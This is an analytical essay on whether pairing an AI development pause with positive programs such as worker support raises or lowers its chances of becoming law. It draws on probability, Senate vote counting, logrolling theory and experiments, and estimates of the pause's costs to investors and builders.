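# Bundling an AI Pause with Positive Programs: Does It Make Enactment More or Less Likely?

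## The claim that a narrower AI policy is easier to enact

An AI pause is a binding halt or cap, temporary or open-ended, on the development of more capable frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train. Supporters mostly want to give researchers time to learn how to keep such systems under human control, and governments time to write rules. Opponents expect a pause to forfeit large economic gains or give the lead to countries that keep building.

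People who favor a pause also disagree about how to ask for it. Some would propose it to lawmakers by itself. Others would combine it with other provisions in a package that lawmakers accept or reject as a whole. The added provisions can be regulatory, such as a new agency, or they can be positive programs, which give people something, such as income support for workers who lose their jobs, public research, infrastructure, or access to the benefits of AI. One argument for proposing the pause alone is that a narrower request is automatically easier to win. This argument is wrong as stated, though it looks like a mathematical truth and its conclusion does hold under a fairly strict condition.

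### What a pause can consist of

The simplest form of pause would stop companies from improving their best models at all. This is the first of four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. A regulator could require companies to spend all of their compute (the chips and electricity that AI runs on) on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group acknowledges that companies might generate data early and train on it later, and that engineers would still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

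Its other three options slow the work without necessarily stopping it. The first would require companies to reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The second would limit them to doing AI research with models that finished training about nine months earlier. Under the third, outside assessors would hold each company to a ceiling on the risk it creates, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. Whether these count as pauses is partly a matter of degree, since a strict enough risk ceiling would stop a company that could not meet it.

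*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of such rules that includes two versions of a full stop. In one, all compute serves customers. In the other, the compute that had been used to make models more capable goes to safety research. The choice matters because a pause removes only part of the risk. Gan separates the risk of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the risk of having a model of a given strength in use. A pause removes the training risk while it lasts, but the risk from models in use continues to accumulate, and in Gan's model safety research reduces it.

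Proposals for international agreements often cap the compute used to train a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a threshold, restrict research that would get around it, track chip production so that new chips reach only monitored data centers, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing systems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a cap would not halt AI progress entirely, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models that stay under the limit.

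Pause proposals differ in duration as well as strictness. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks), potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. Finke prefers a fixed term, after which a new organization sets the conditions for resuming, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Lawmakers can also restrict frontier AI indirectly by halting construction of the data centers it depends on. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill of this kind, which Leicht treats as one version of a pause in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing in any form.

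The clearest example of a pause proposed on its own is a one-sentence statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon. More than 71,000 people have since signed. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the proposal is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and that it only requires adequate safety measures. But a prohibition that lasts until its conditions are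 met is an open-ended pause on one class of systems.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, set prison terms of up to 20 years, and make it US policy to seek agreements abroad. Their summary lists no income support or public investment, so the package has no positive program. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, does have one. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would also spread AI and its benefits broadly.

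### The argument from probability

In conversation, people usually make this claim loosely. For example, a participant in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A is far more complex than Plan S, which would only halt the training of more capable systems, and "has many more points of failure".

The strict form starts from a rule that nobody disputes. Take any two events. The probability that both happen is never greater than the probability that one of them happens:

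P(pause and program) ≤ P(pause)

A pause is at least as likely to become law as a pause combined with another provision, because every future in which both become law is also one in which the pause does. Each further provision can lower the probability that the whole package passes but cannot raise it. If a package had five parts, each with an independent 80 percent chance of passing, all five would pass only about 33 percent of the time. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone, and anyone who thinks a package has better prospects than a pause alone appears to be making it.

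But the rule compares two outcomes under one set of circumstances. Given what advocates have proposed, and given everything else that is going on, the pause and the program together cannot be likelier than the pause. An advocate faces a different comparison, between two courses of action: the chance of getting a pause after proposing it alone, and the chance after proposing a package. Written out, the rule guarantees that

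P(pause and program, if the package is the proposal) ≤ P(pause, if the package is the proposal).

Under the conjunction rule, a given proposal can't be more likely to produce both a pause and positive programs than to produce a pause. The rule doesn't establish whether proposing the two together makes a pause more or less likely than proposing the pause alone. Similarly, a buyer can never be more likely to take a house and its furniture than to take the house, but offering the furniture may still sell a house that would otherwise go unsold.

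Some invented numbers make the point concrete.

| What becomes law | Advocates propose the pause alone | Advocates propose the package |
|---|---|---|
| Pause and program | 1% | 18% |
| Pause without program | 9% | 2% |
| Program without pause | 19% | 15% |
| Neither | 71% | 65% |
| Any pause (first two rows) | 10% | 20% |

The rule holds in both columns, since 1 is less than 10 and 18 is less than 20. But advocates who propose the package get both the pause and the program 18 percent of the time, while those who propose the pause alone get a pause only 10 percent of the time. The rule would still hold if the two columns were swapped, so advocates can't use it to determine which proposal has the better chance.

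The five-part calculation has a related flaw. Multiplying five 80 percent chances together assumes that each part must pass separately and that its chances don't depend on the other parts. When legislators cast a single vote on a package, the parts pass or fail together, and a given part may be the reason some legislators vote yes. The worry about points of failure is stronger after a law passes, when an agency has to make every part of a complicated scheme work.

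Some of the confusion comes from the word "achievable". *Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, and distinguishes two senses of the word. In the yes-or-no sense, only hard constraints such as the laws of nature make something infeasible. A pause is feasible in this sense, and even Leicht grants that a government could shut down the AI supply chain, at a cost. The other sense comes in degrees, and philosophers commonly define it as the probability of success if someone tried. Proposing a pause alone and proposing it as part of a package are different ways of trying, so "how achievable is a pause?" has no single answer until the speaker specifies which attempt they mean.

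### Counting votes

The approval a policy needs in the United States depends on its legal form. An ordinary bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate, but for most bills 60 of the 100 senators must first agree to end debate. The president must then sign the bill, or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Certain budget bills can pass the Senate without 60 votes, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Those rules would probably exclude a pause but might allow a spending program. The House does not vote on consent to a treaty, but two thirds of the senators present must approve it, which is 67 if all attend. A pause that binds other countries may therefore need more Senate votes than a domestic one, unless the president and Congress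 give the agreement some other legal form.

Adding programs to an AI pause could help or hurt its chances of getting the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, depending on how many senators the programs attract and how many they put off. Suppose 48 senators would vote for the pause with or without the programs. Another 15 would vote for the package but not for the pause alone, perhaps because they doubt the catastrophic risks but want help for workers at home. Five would vote for the pause alone but not for the package, because they object to the spending, and the remaining 32 would vote against both. The pause alone would fail with 53 votes, and the package would pass with 63. If the same 48 senators supported both proposals, but only 6 supported just the package and 13 supported just the pause, the pause alone would get 61 votes and the package 54.

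Both cases depend on how many votes the program gains, how many it loses, and whether the total reaches 60. The pivotal voter is the senator whose support decides whether a proposal reaches that number. An addition doesn't change the count if it only pleases senators who were already voting yes or makes firm opponents slightly less hostile.

This gives the condition under which the narrow request really is at least as easy. Every legislator who would vote for the package must also be willing to vote for the pause alone, and the agenda must otherwise be the same. If the package's supporters are all among the pause's supporters, the pause can only have as many votes or more, and under any voting rule where an extra yes never hurts, it passes whenever the package would. The same must go for the president, who has to be willing to sign the bare pause if willing to sign the package. Since nobody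 knows in advance how the votes will fall, it must hold in each way they might fall, and then the probability for the pause alone is at least as high. (The condition is sufficient without being necessary. In the second example six senators violate it, and the narrow version still wins because the program drives away more.)

The condition also requires the two versions to be otherwise the same, meaning that party leaders give them equal floor time, committees with similar views handle them, lobbyists spend the same amount against them, and the news on the day of the vote is the same. A bill that funds retraining goes to committees that might never see a bill that only halts training runs, and the chairs of those committees may be friendlier or more hostile. Leaders may also give a large bill floor time that they would refuse a small one.

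For AI, the first half of the claim is most plausible when the additions offer nothing that a wavering senator wants. It fails if even one senator would accept a pause to get something else in the bill. Leicht, who opposes a pause, thinks such people make up most of any possible majority. In Leicht's view, only a broad alignment of groups worried about jobs, concentrated wealth, the environment and catastrophic risk could bring a pause close to the votes it needs, and nearly all of those interests have larger lobbies and constituencies than catastrophic risk does. A writer in *What happens after we stop AI*, another LessWrong discussion, makes a similar argument about messaging, saying that "Stop AI" has limited potential as a rallying cry because it offers only to make things worse more slowly.

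These are two commentators' political judgments, not findings based on vote counts. Leicht also gives a reason to doubt that breadth wins votes. A coalition of the populist left and the populist right can put off the moderates whose votes decide the outcome: "Clown cars rarely fit 60 U.S. Senators." In that case, the sponsors' reputations would lose the bill votes however many provisions it had, and dropping the positive program would not win them back.

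### Narrow and weak

Part of the appeal of a narrow proposal comes from confusing narrowness (having few parts) with weakness (requiring little). Weak proposals do tend to meet less resistance, and many narrow bills are also weak, so people can easily mistake the effect of weakness for an effect of narrowness.

The AI Futures Project's options show that a policy with fewer parts can be stricter than one with more. The full stop has one part, which requires all compute to go to customers. The compute floors have two, one for customers and one for safety research, but they are weaker because in the group's example they leave 5 percent of compute for making models more capable. A company would presumably fight the floors less hard, and a senator who voted for them would do so for reasons unrelated to the number of clauses. The model lag also has one part, but it is much stronger if the regulator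 sets the lag at twenty months rather than two.

A fair test of the narrow strategy would compare the same pause, with the same length and penalties, with and without a program attached. Comparing a reporting requirement that passed with a sweeping bill that died does not isolate the effect of breadth, because the two also differ in strength. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the Sanders–Casar bill as facing long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it fails, its breadth will be only one of several possible explanations, and its permanent ban with prison terms seems a more likely one.

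Opinion polls can be misread in the same way. In a US poll that Hardin reports for the Future of Life Institute, 73 percent backed robust regulation of AI and 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. The nine-point gap is only suggestive, because the questions differ in wording and the sponsor is an advocacy group. Any real difference in support would reflect the strength of the rules, since neither question bundled a rule with a program.

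### Three kinds of success

The phrase "easier to enact" also leaves unclear what advocates count as success. They could mean that some version of the proposal becomes law, that the law still includes a pause that binds the companies it was meant to bind, or that the pause lasts as long as its purpose requires and achieves that purpose.

Which strategy ranks higher can depend on what counts as enactment. In the invented table, some version of the package becomes law 35 percent of the time, against 10 percent for the pause alone. But 15 percent of the time the program passes without the pause, so the package enacts a pause only 20 percent of the time. Suppose that bargaining over the package badly weakens the pause in half of those cases, through exemptions or a threshold that no company would reach, while a pause that passes alone stays intact four times in five. The package then delivers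 an intact pause 10 percent of the time and the narrow bill 8 percent. If bargaining badly weakens the pause in three quarters of the cases, the package delivers an intact pause 5 percent of the time, and the narrow bill still delivers one 8 percent of the time.

Leicht expects something like the worse case. When the coalition settles the details, the people who care most about catastrophic risk will not be its most powerful members, and the others will trade away what they do not need. Such a coalition might deliver a pause without the export ban, or limits on releasing models without limits on how companies use them internally. Election timing makes this worse, because politicians with a majority ready for a domestic halt will pass it and promise to deal with the harder parts later. This forecast relies on Leicht's view that no narrower coalition could pass a pause. Someone who believed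 a pause could pass alone could easily avoid the problem by pursuing it alone.

A vote in Congress cannot ensure that a pause lasts. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, and Gan, relying on the AI Futures Project's estimates, assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A national pause longer than that lead would require other countries to join, and an international pause would require them to stay. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies a condition under which the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and ends. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave. A positive program might give members, or voters at home, a reason to keep a pause going, but it might equally give them a benefit that they would keep if the pause collapsed.

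Leicht argues that a US halt without an enforceable treaty would be worse than no halt, because chips, money and talent would move to countries where American voters have no say. Someone who accepts this should prefer whichever proposal is less likely to produce a US halt without such a treaty.

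## Vote trading: passing together what would fail apart

A package can win votes that a pause alone would not when legislators feel strongly about different things. Some may badly want a pause and mildly dislike a jobs program, while others badly want the jobs program and mildly dislike a pause. Neither group can pass its own measure alone, but they may be able to pass both by voting for each other's. Political scientists call this exchange logrolling, and it is the clearest reason to think a broad proposal could pass where a narrow one fails. The theory behind it also explains why such deals tend to break down.

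### Strong and weak preferences

Majority voting gives every vote equal weight, however much or little the voter cares. Gordon Tullock's *Problems of Majority Voting* (1959) works out some consequences using the example of a township of 100 farmers, which Buchanan and Tullock (1962) reused in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. Four or five farmers depend on each local road, and all 100 pay for every repair through their property tax. If the farmers vote on each repair separately, every repair fails, because about 95 of them would be paying for a road they don't use. So each farmer agrees to vote for repairs to other people's roads in exchange for votes to repair their own, until at least 51 farmers will vote for it.

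Such a trade benefits both sides because each gives up something it cares little about to get something it cares about a lot. Buchanan and Tullock add that trading changes the result only when a minority feels more strongly than the majority it faces. If the majority cares at least as much, it can match any offer.

Opponents of a measure can trade votes too. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a proposal to bar Southern Democrats from free radio time. It might pass a national referendum on mild support, but it would never get through Congress, because the representatives of the threatened minority would promise their votes on other matters to anyone who helped defeat it. An AI pause could be in a similar position. Polls that find majorities for strict rules on AI, like the one Hardin reported, don't measure how much people would give up to get them. If legislators' support for a pause is wide but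 mild, and a few members from states with large AI industries strongly oppose it, vote trading will help those members defeat it.

### Three blocs and two measures

Suppose a chamber has 100 seats and a bill needs 60 votes. The table gives the value each member of three blocs places on a pause and on a jobs program, compared with passing neither. The value of the package is the sum of the two.

| What passes | Bloc A (35 seats) | Bloc B (25 seats) | Bloc C (40 seats) | Votes in favor | Total over all seats |
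|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause alone | +3 | −1 | −2 | 35 | 0 |
| Program alone | −1 | +3 | −2 | 25 | −40 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | −4 | 60 | −40 |

Each measure fails by a wide margin when members vote on it alone. Together they pass, because A's members like the pause more than they dislike the program, and B's members like the program more than they dislike the pause. B's members are the pivotal voters, and they would vote for a package but never for a pause alone. With such voters, a pause alone is no longer guaranteed to be at least as easy to pass as a package.

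The result depends heavily on how much B dislikes the pause. If B valued it at −4 instead of −1, the package would be worth −1 to B and would get only A's 35 votes. A larger program might rescue the deal. If doubling the program doubled its value to each bloc, the package would be worth +2 to B and +1 to A, and would pass. But A would reject any program more than three times the original size, so if B's dislike of the pause reached −9, no program could win both blocs. The package also has exactly 60 votes, so a single defection would defeat it.

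### Why the two sides need a single bill

Now suppose that A and B agree to trade but vote on the measures separately, with the program first. A votes for the program and it passes. When the pause comes up, B already has what it wanted and would only lose a point by voting yes, so it votes no and the pause fails. A ends up worse off than if it had never made the deal. A expects this, so it refuses to vote for the program, and neither measure passes. Reversing the order only changes which side risks being cheated. A single bill solves the problem because A and B vote on both measures at once.

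People return such favors too rarely for a trading partner to rely on them. In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) put 219 participants at the University of Konstanz into committees of three. Each committee voted on three bills, each of which gave one member 6 points and cost the other two members 2 points each. Among members whose own bill had passed, only 18 to 30 percent, depending on the version of the experiment, supported a later bill that cost them points. Many members still risked supporting someone else's bill before their own came up. When the committee had turned down a package and could see how each member voted on the separate bills, 66 percent took that risk, compared with 37 percent under a secret ballot.

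The participants could not talk to one another, and the experimenters reshuffled the committees every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Legislators, however, bargain with the same colleagues for years. Carrubba and Volden modeled this repeated bargaining in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, and the coalitions that form in their model are just large enough to sustain cooperation. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) explains that in models of this kind, legislators keep their promises if they care enough about future deals, because anyone who cheats will have their own measures voted down later.

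In the three-bloc example, B saves 1 point now by breaking its promise on the pause, but loses the 2 points it would have gained from each later bargain of the same kind. If A would never deal with B again after being cheated, B should keep its word as long as each bargain has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. But if B valued the pause at −2.5, it would save 2.5 points by cheating and lose only half a point per future bargain, so the chance of another bargain would have to be at least five in six. Reputation can therefore secure small concessions much more easily than large ones. Voting for a pause on frontier AI is likely to be a large concession for a legislator who opposes it, so pause supporters need a single bill more than people who trade votes on roads do.

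A legislator may also vote against a package in the hope of getting the part they like by itself. In Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, some committees could first vote on all three bills as one package, which would have given every member a net gain of 2 points. Any member could veto it, and the committee then voted on the bills one by one. The package failed in 64 percent of cases when the later votes were open and in 48 percent when they were secret. With open voting, the members whose own bill came up first were mostly responsible. They vetoed the package 47 percent of the time overall and about 70 percent by the late rounds, having learned that they could expect 7.5 points after a veto and only 6 from the package.

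A package is much easier to block when every member has a veto than under a 60-vote rule, so the failure rates don't carry over to Congress. But the motive for blocking still applies, since a senator who expects the jobs program to pass next year anyway has no reason to accept a pause in exchange for it. The order of votes also matters. Fischbacher and Schudy found in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* that trading coalitions favor proposals that come up early, even when a committee's chair chooses the order.

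### How a winning package comes apart

Once the package is on the table, B would prefer to keep the program and drop the pause, which would raise B's gain from 2 points to 3. C would prefer that too, since it would lose 2 points instead of 4. Together they have 65 votes. But A and C both dislike the program by itself, so 75 votes favor passing nothing over passing the program alone. Then 60 votes favor the package over nothing, which brings the chamber back to where it started. This cycle can continue indefinitely, because for every outcome there is another that at least 60 members prefer. The chamber can also cycle through the pause, with A and C removing the program with 75 votes and B and C then defeating the pause with 65.

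Buchanan and Tullock's farmers face the same difficulty. If 51 of them agree to repair only one another's roads, the other 49 can form a new majority by promising excellent roads to just two members of the coalition. That majority is just as easy to break up. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, proved that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same ones that produce cycles of this kind.

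Casella and Macé trace the reason to a 1967 article by R. E. Park. If most members oppose a measure in a package, they would prefer the package without it, as long as their opinion of the measure doesn't depend on what else passes. So some majority always prefers a smaller version of a package made of unpopular measures.

Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, a pause could fail there even with majority support. If 53 senators would vote for a pause by itself, the other 47 would be too few to remove it from a package, and the positive program would need to attract only seven more votes. A package built around a bloc of 35 would be much less secure, because the other 65 senators could remove the pause. A positive program is therefore more reliable for adding the last few votes to a coalition than for building one from a minority.

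Even in the three-bloc chamber, B might not take the first step around the circle, which is to help C remove the pause. If it does, A and C will then vote down the program, and B will end up with nothing. B should therefore keep supporting the package unless it trusts C to vote for the program afterward. C would promise to do so, because it prefers the program alone to the package, but once the pause was gone, C would do better to break its promise. The distrust that makes it hard to trade across two votes thus helps hold a single bill together. That protection disappears if C can reliably deliver the program, for example by putting it in another bill that is certain to pass.

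The protection also weakens after the package becomes law. Once B has its program, it can join C in a new bill to repeal the pause. Some real packages have lost their restrictions this way. A can threaten to help C repeal the program in return, but by then people are receiving its benefits and will defend them.

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) model votes as paper ballots that members hand to one another before voting starts, so nobody can go back on a trade. If the three blocs traded this way, B would give A its 25 ballots on the pause, and A would give B its 35 ballots on the program. A would then hold 60 ballots on the pause, and B would hold 60 on the program. B and C would still like to remove the pause, but they couldn't, because they would have only C's 40 ballots on it.

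Casella and Palfrey proved that for any number of voters and proposals, some series of mutually beneficial trades leads to a point where no group wants to trade further. With two proposals, trading can end only in the result the committee would have reached without it or in the reverse of that result on both proposals. In this example, either both proposals pass or neither does, so the program can't pass alone. Their proof assumes simple majority rule, but the ballot count above works with a 60-vote threshold. Legislators can't hand over their votes, but a single bill has the same effect during one roll call, and party leaders can protect it before the vote by refusing to allow amendments.

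### Gains for the traders and losses for others

The package passes even though it lowers the total value across all seats by 40 points. A and B together gain 120 points, and C loses 160. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) identified the general problem that a trade helps the people who make it but can harm everyone else. A trade that raises the total can produce the same vote count. If C valued each measure at −1 instead of −2, the same 60 members would pass the same package, and the total would rise by 40 points.

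The total measures what the legislators want, assuming that a point means the same to each of them. Someone who thinks C underestimates the danger of advanced AI would say that C undervalues the pause and that the package is worth passing whatever its total. But that argument defends only the pause, which in this example has a total of zero by itself. The whole loss comes from the program that A accepted to get the pause.

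Riker and Brams also showed that vote trading can leave everyone worse off, including the traders. In an example from their article that Casella and Macé work through, three legislators face six proposals that would all pass, giving each legislator a total of 2 points. Each pair of legislators can trade votes to defeat two of the proposals, which gains each partner 2 points and costs the third legislator 6. After all three pairs have traded, all six proposals fail, and each legislator has gained 4 points and lost 6, ending with 0 points instead of 2. A legislator who refuses to trade still loses 6 points if the other two make a deal. Uslaner and Davis (1975) found in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that this paradox can arise even under a unanimity rule.

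Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading probably benefits society but systematic trading may not. A bill that joins one pause to one program is an occasional trade, but if it grows to hold dozens of bargains, each leaving people outside it worse off, it looks more like their paradox of vote trading.

Scholars disagree about how well logrolling works overall. An essay in American Affairs cites a 1972 article by Dennis Mueller, Geoffrey Philpotts and Jaroslav Vanek to argue that it nearly always brings a society close to Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Casella and Macé, reviewing the theory, conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient. Much of the disagreement comes from using different standards. The three-bloc package is Pareto optimal, because A or B would lose from any change to it, but it destroys 40 points of value. An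 advocate who hears that vote trading is efficient should ask whether that refers to Pareto optimality or total value.

### What happens when people trade votes

In a laboratory study, Casella and Palfrey (2017) let people trade votes with no risk of being cheated. They put 85 Columbia University students in committees of five, which faced two or three proposals. Each student saw how many points every member would earn from each result. Students had two or three minutes, or longer if trading continued, to offer a vote on one proposal in exchange for a vote on another. The computer then cast every vote as its holder preferred.

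Almost all the groups traded. In 76 percent of the rounds with two proposals and 64 percent of those with three, trading ended where no pair of members could gain from another exchange. Students also ended up with more votes on the proposals where the theory predicted they would buy, and fewer where it predicted they would sell.

But the trades often didn't change what passed. In every version of the experiment, the most common result was the one the committee would have reached without trading. Only 17 to 26 percent of trades brought both partners an immediate gain, though random trading would have done so just 1 to 3 percent of the time. Students tended to accumulate votes on the proposals they cared about most, including votes that made no difference to the outcome. Once one side had more votes than it needed, no single vote could change the result, so later trades brought no gain. Judged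 at the end of a round, a trade was about twice as likely to have left its partners worse off as better off.

These committees lacked the party leaders, staff and discussion that help legislators find deals and keep them. Still, the study suggests that people can fail to make a profitable trade even when every preference is public and no one can break a promise. Advocates who count on a jobs program to bring in votes for a pause will therefore probably need someone to put the deal together.

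Trades are harder to observe in real legislatures. Members who vote against their constituents' interests rarely advertise it, and much of the trading happens while committees write a bill, before any recorded vote. Casella and Palfrey cite the economist Thomas Stratmann, who found recorded votes that members of Congress cast against their constituents' interests and attributed a substantial share of them to vote trading. Some of his evidence came from farm bills, which combine help for growers of different crops.

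Congress has also used a cheaper kind of vote trade. In *Greasing the Wheels*, the political scientist Diana Evans argues that congressional leaders build majorities for broader bills with pork-barrel projects, meaning public spending that benefits a particular district. Members often secured this money through earmarks, which direct funds to a named local project. The essay in American Affairs describes earmarks as a special case of logrolling that lets even a single member influence policy against an apathetic or hostile majority. Congress gave up earmarks for some years and later restored them, but party control and polarization also changed, so comparing the periods can't easily isolate the effect of earmarks on lawmaking.

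An earmark burdens the other partner much less than the jobs program in the three-bloc example does. If each of B's 25 members accepted a local project worth 3 points to them, A might lose a tenth of a point instead of a whole one. A would then have room to offer much larger projects, which might keep B in the deal even if B disliked the pause far more. But a new road or laboratory may not be worth 3 points to a senator who thinks a pause would damage the economy. Spending can also rise quickly, since A's members will want projects too. This happens in Buchanan and Tullock's township, where each farmer counts only the cost of the roads in their own deals, and every road ends up in better repair than the people living along it would rationally choose to pay for.

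## Paying those who would lose from a pause

Vote trading brings in legislators who want something unrelated to AI. A package can also offer something to the people a pause would hurt, in the hope that they and the legislators who answer to them will stop opposing it. Such an offer is a side payment, a benefit for a party that would otherwise lose from a measure. It can be money, a contract, a tax base or a military program. How much the package must offer depends on how much each group stands to lose and which groups' support the bill needs.

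### Who bears the cost

Estimates of what a pause would cost are scarce. An investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor (2026) made one, partly to protect personal savings and partly to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In the scenario, an international agency drastically limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI progresses at a fifth of its usual speed. Afterward, regulators let AI improve at about half the unregulated rate. The table gives the median estimates for share prices. Hyperscalers are the large cloud companies, here Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

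| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier AI companies | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Companies that build AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 28% | 18% |

The immediate loss would be about $20 trillion. Anyone with a retirement fund would be affected, since even companies with little connection to AI lose 12 percent at first. But most of the loss is gains that investors expect and do not yet have. The estimate assumes that without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to climb to 30 percent a year by 2040, and that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. If AI is less central to growth and needs fewer new training runs to be valuable, total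 share value falls by 19 percent instead of 28. With the opposite assumptions, it falls by 36 percent. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a loss of 27.5 percent for one year and 29.6 percent for four. If that is right, offering a shorter pause would do little to win over investors.

The stock market fell in November 2026 even though no AI pause was in place. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 10 percent, or more than $4 trillion, in a week. Investors had begun to doubt that AI would earn back what companies were spending on it. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects $7 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure through 2030 and only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. If much of this investment was never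 going to pay off, some of the losses in the table would happen anyway, and a pause would cost investors less than the estimate implies. But Croucher notes that hyperscalers increasingly borrow to build. A company with large debts has more reason to fight anything that delays its revenue.

MacCarthy and Klaus think a slowdown could even help the AI companies. They describe the race to train better models as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company spends heavily because its rivals do, although all would be better off spending less. Once data centers become harder to build, companies can spend less on training and more on serving customers, which brings in the revenue. A binding pause would end the dilemma more completely, because no company would have to trust its rivals to stop. MacCarthy and Klaus concede that a business built on serving customers might fail too, since corporate buyers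 have become more careful about AI spending.

Share prices gave this idea some support on September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an index of chipmakers fell almost 6 percent that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1 to 2 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building and collect the returns on what they already owned. The evidence is weak, because investors were also worried about oil prices and interest rates that day, and Amodei's call was not binding. The price moves also fit poorly with the estimate that hyperscalers would lose a third of their value. The two could be consistent if a mild slowdown spares the hyperscalers a costly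 race and a drastic one takes away the growth they built for.

For builders, the type of pause matters more than its strictness. A ban on large training runs would leave cloud companies free to build data centers for their customers, but a halt on construction would stop the builders' work. *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (Juriga and Ray, 2026) reports that US spending on data center projects rose by over 32 percent in 2025, while construction spending as a whole fell. Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, counts 3,146 US data centers due to start construction between 2026 and 2030, worth $3 trillion. Contractors protested when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new permits in July 2026 until the state had rules for very large data centers (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first*). Aracich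 (2026) objected on behalf of Long Island's building trades in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*.

Labor as a whole is less united. Unions like the construction work but fear that AI will replace other jobs (Bomey 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). Some have sided with the industry, and AI companies and unions have reportedly formed a group to work with governments on standards for data centers (Nichols 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). The towns and states that expect data centers are divided too. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41 percent of planned US capacity is in states that back a pause on building, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Many of the places that would lose a data center would need no payment, because their voters don't want the data center.

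The cost to the wider economy may be smaller than the market losses suggest. The research firm Capital Economics estimated in November 2026 that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The US imports much of its AI hardware, so Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more. The estimate assumes that investors pull back while demand for AI services holds up. A legal halt on training could do more damage, though it would also leave those services running.

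Two other groups would suffer losses that have no market price. Users could keep their current models but would wait longer for better ones, some of which might have sped up medical research. Security officials would worry that a rival country was using the time to catch up.

### The price of a vote

Advocates don't need to compensate everyone who would lose from a pause. Suppose that 53 senators would vote for a pause, seven short of the 60 it needs. Each of the other 47 would need some minimum benefit to find voting yes as attractive as voting no. If the seven who need the least would require 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 points of benefit, advocates can win their votes with 16 points. A senator whose state depends on frontier AI companies might require 50, but advocates don't need that vote. The benefits needed to pass a pause can thus be far smaller than the total losses it causes.

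It is hard to give each senator exactly the compensation needed to win their vote. Nobody knows the amounts, and senators who expect compensation will exaggerate what they need. Some who already support the pause may pretend to be undecided. Legislation also tends to treat similar people alike, so a program that helps construction workers in one state will usually help them everywhere. If all seven recruits received the same 4 points, the total would be 28. If the states of the 53 supporters received the same benefits, the total would be 240.

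Senators respond to the losses they hear about, and which losses they hear about depends on who is organized. Ten thousand unionized electricians can change what it takes to win a senator's vote much more than millions of users who would have liked a better model in two years. Senators also have to consider blame. After the November 2026 elections, President Trump wrote that Democratic gains had caused the stock market to crash, although MacCarthy and Klaus point out that AI stocks were already falling before the election. A senator who backs a pause can expect to be blamed for the next market fall, whatever causes it.

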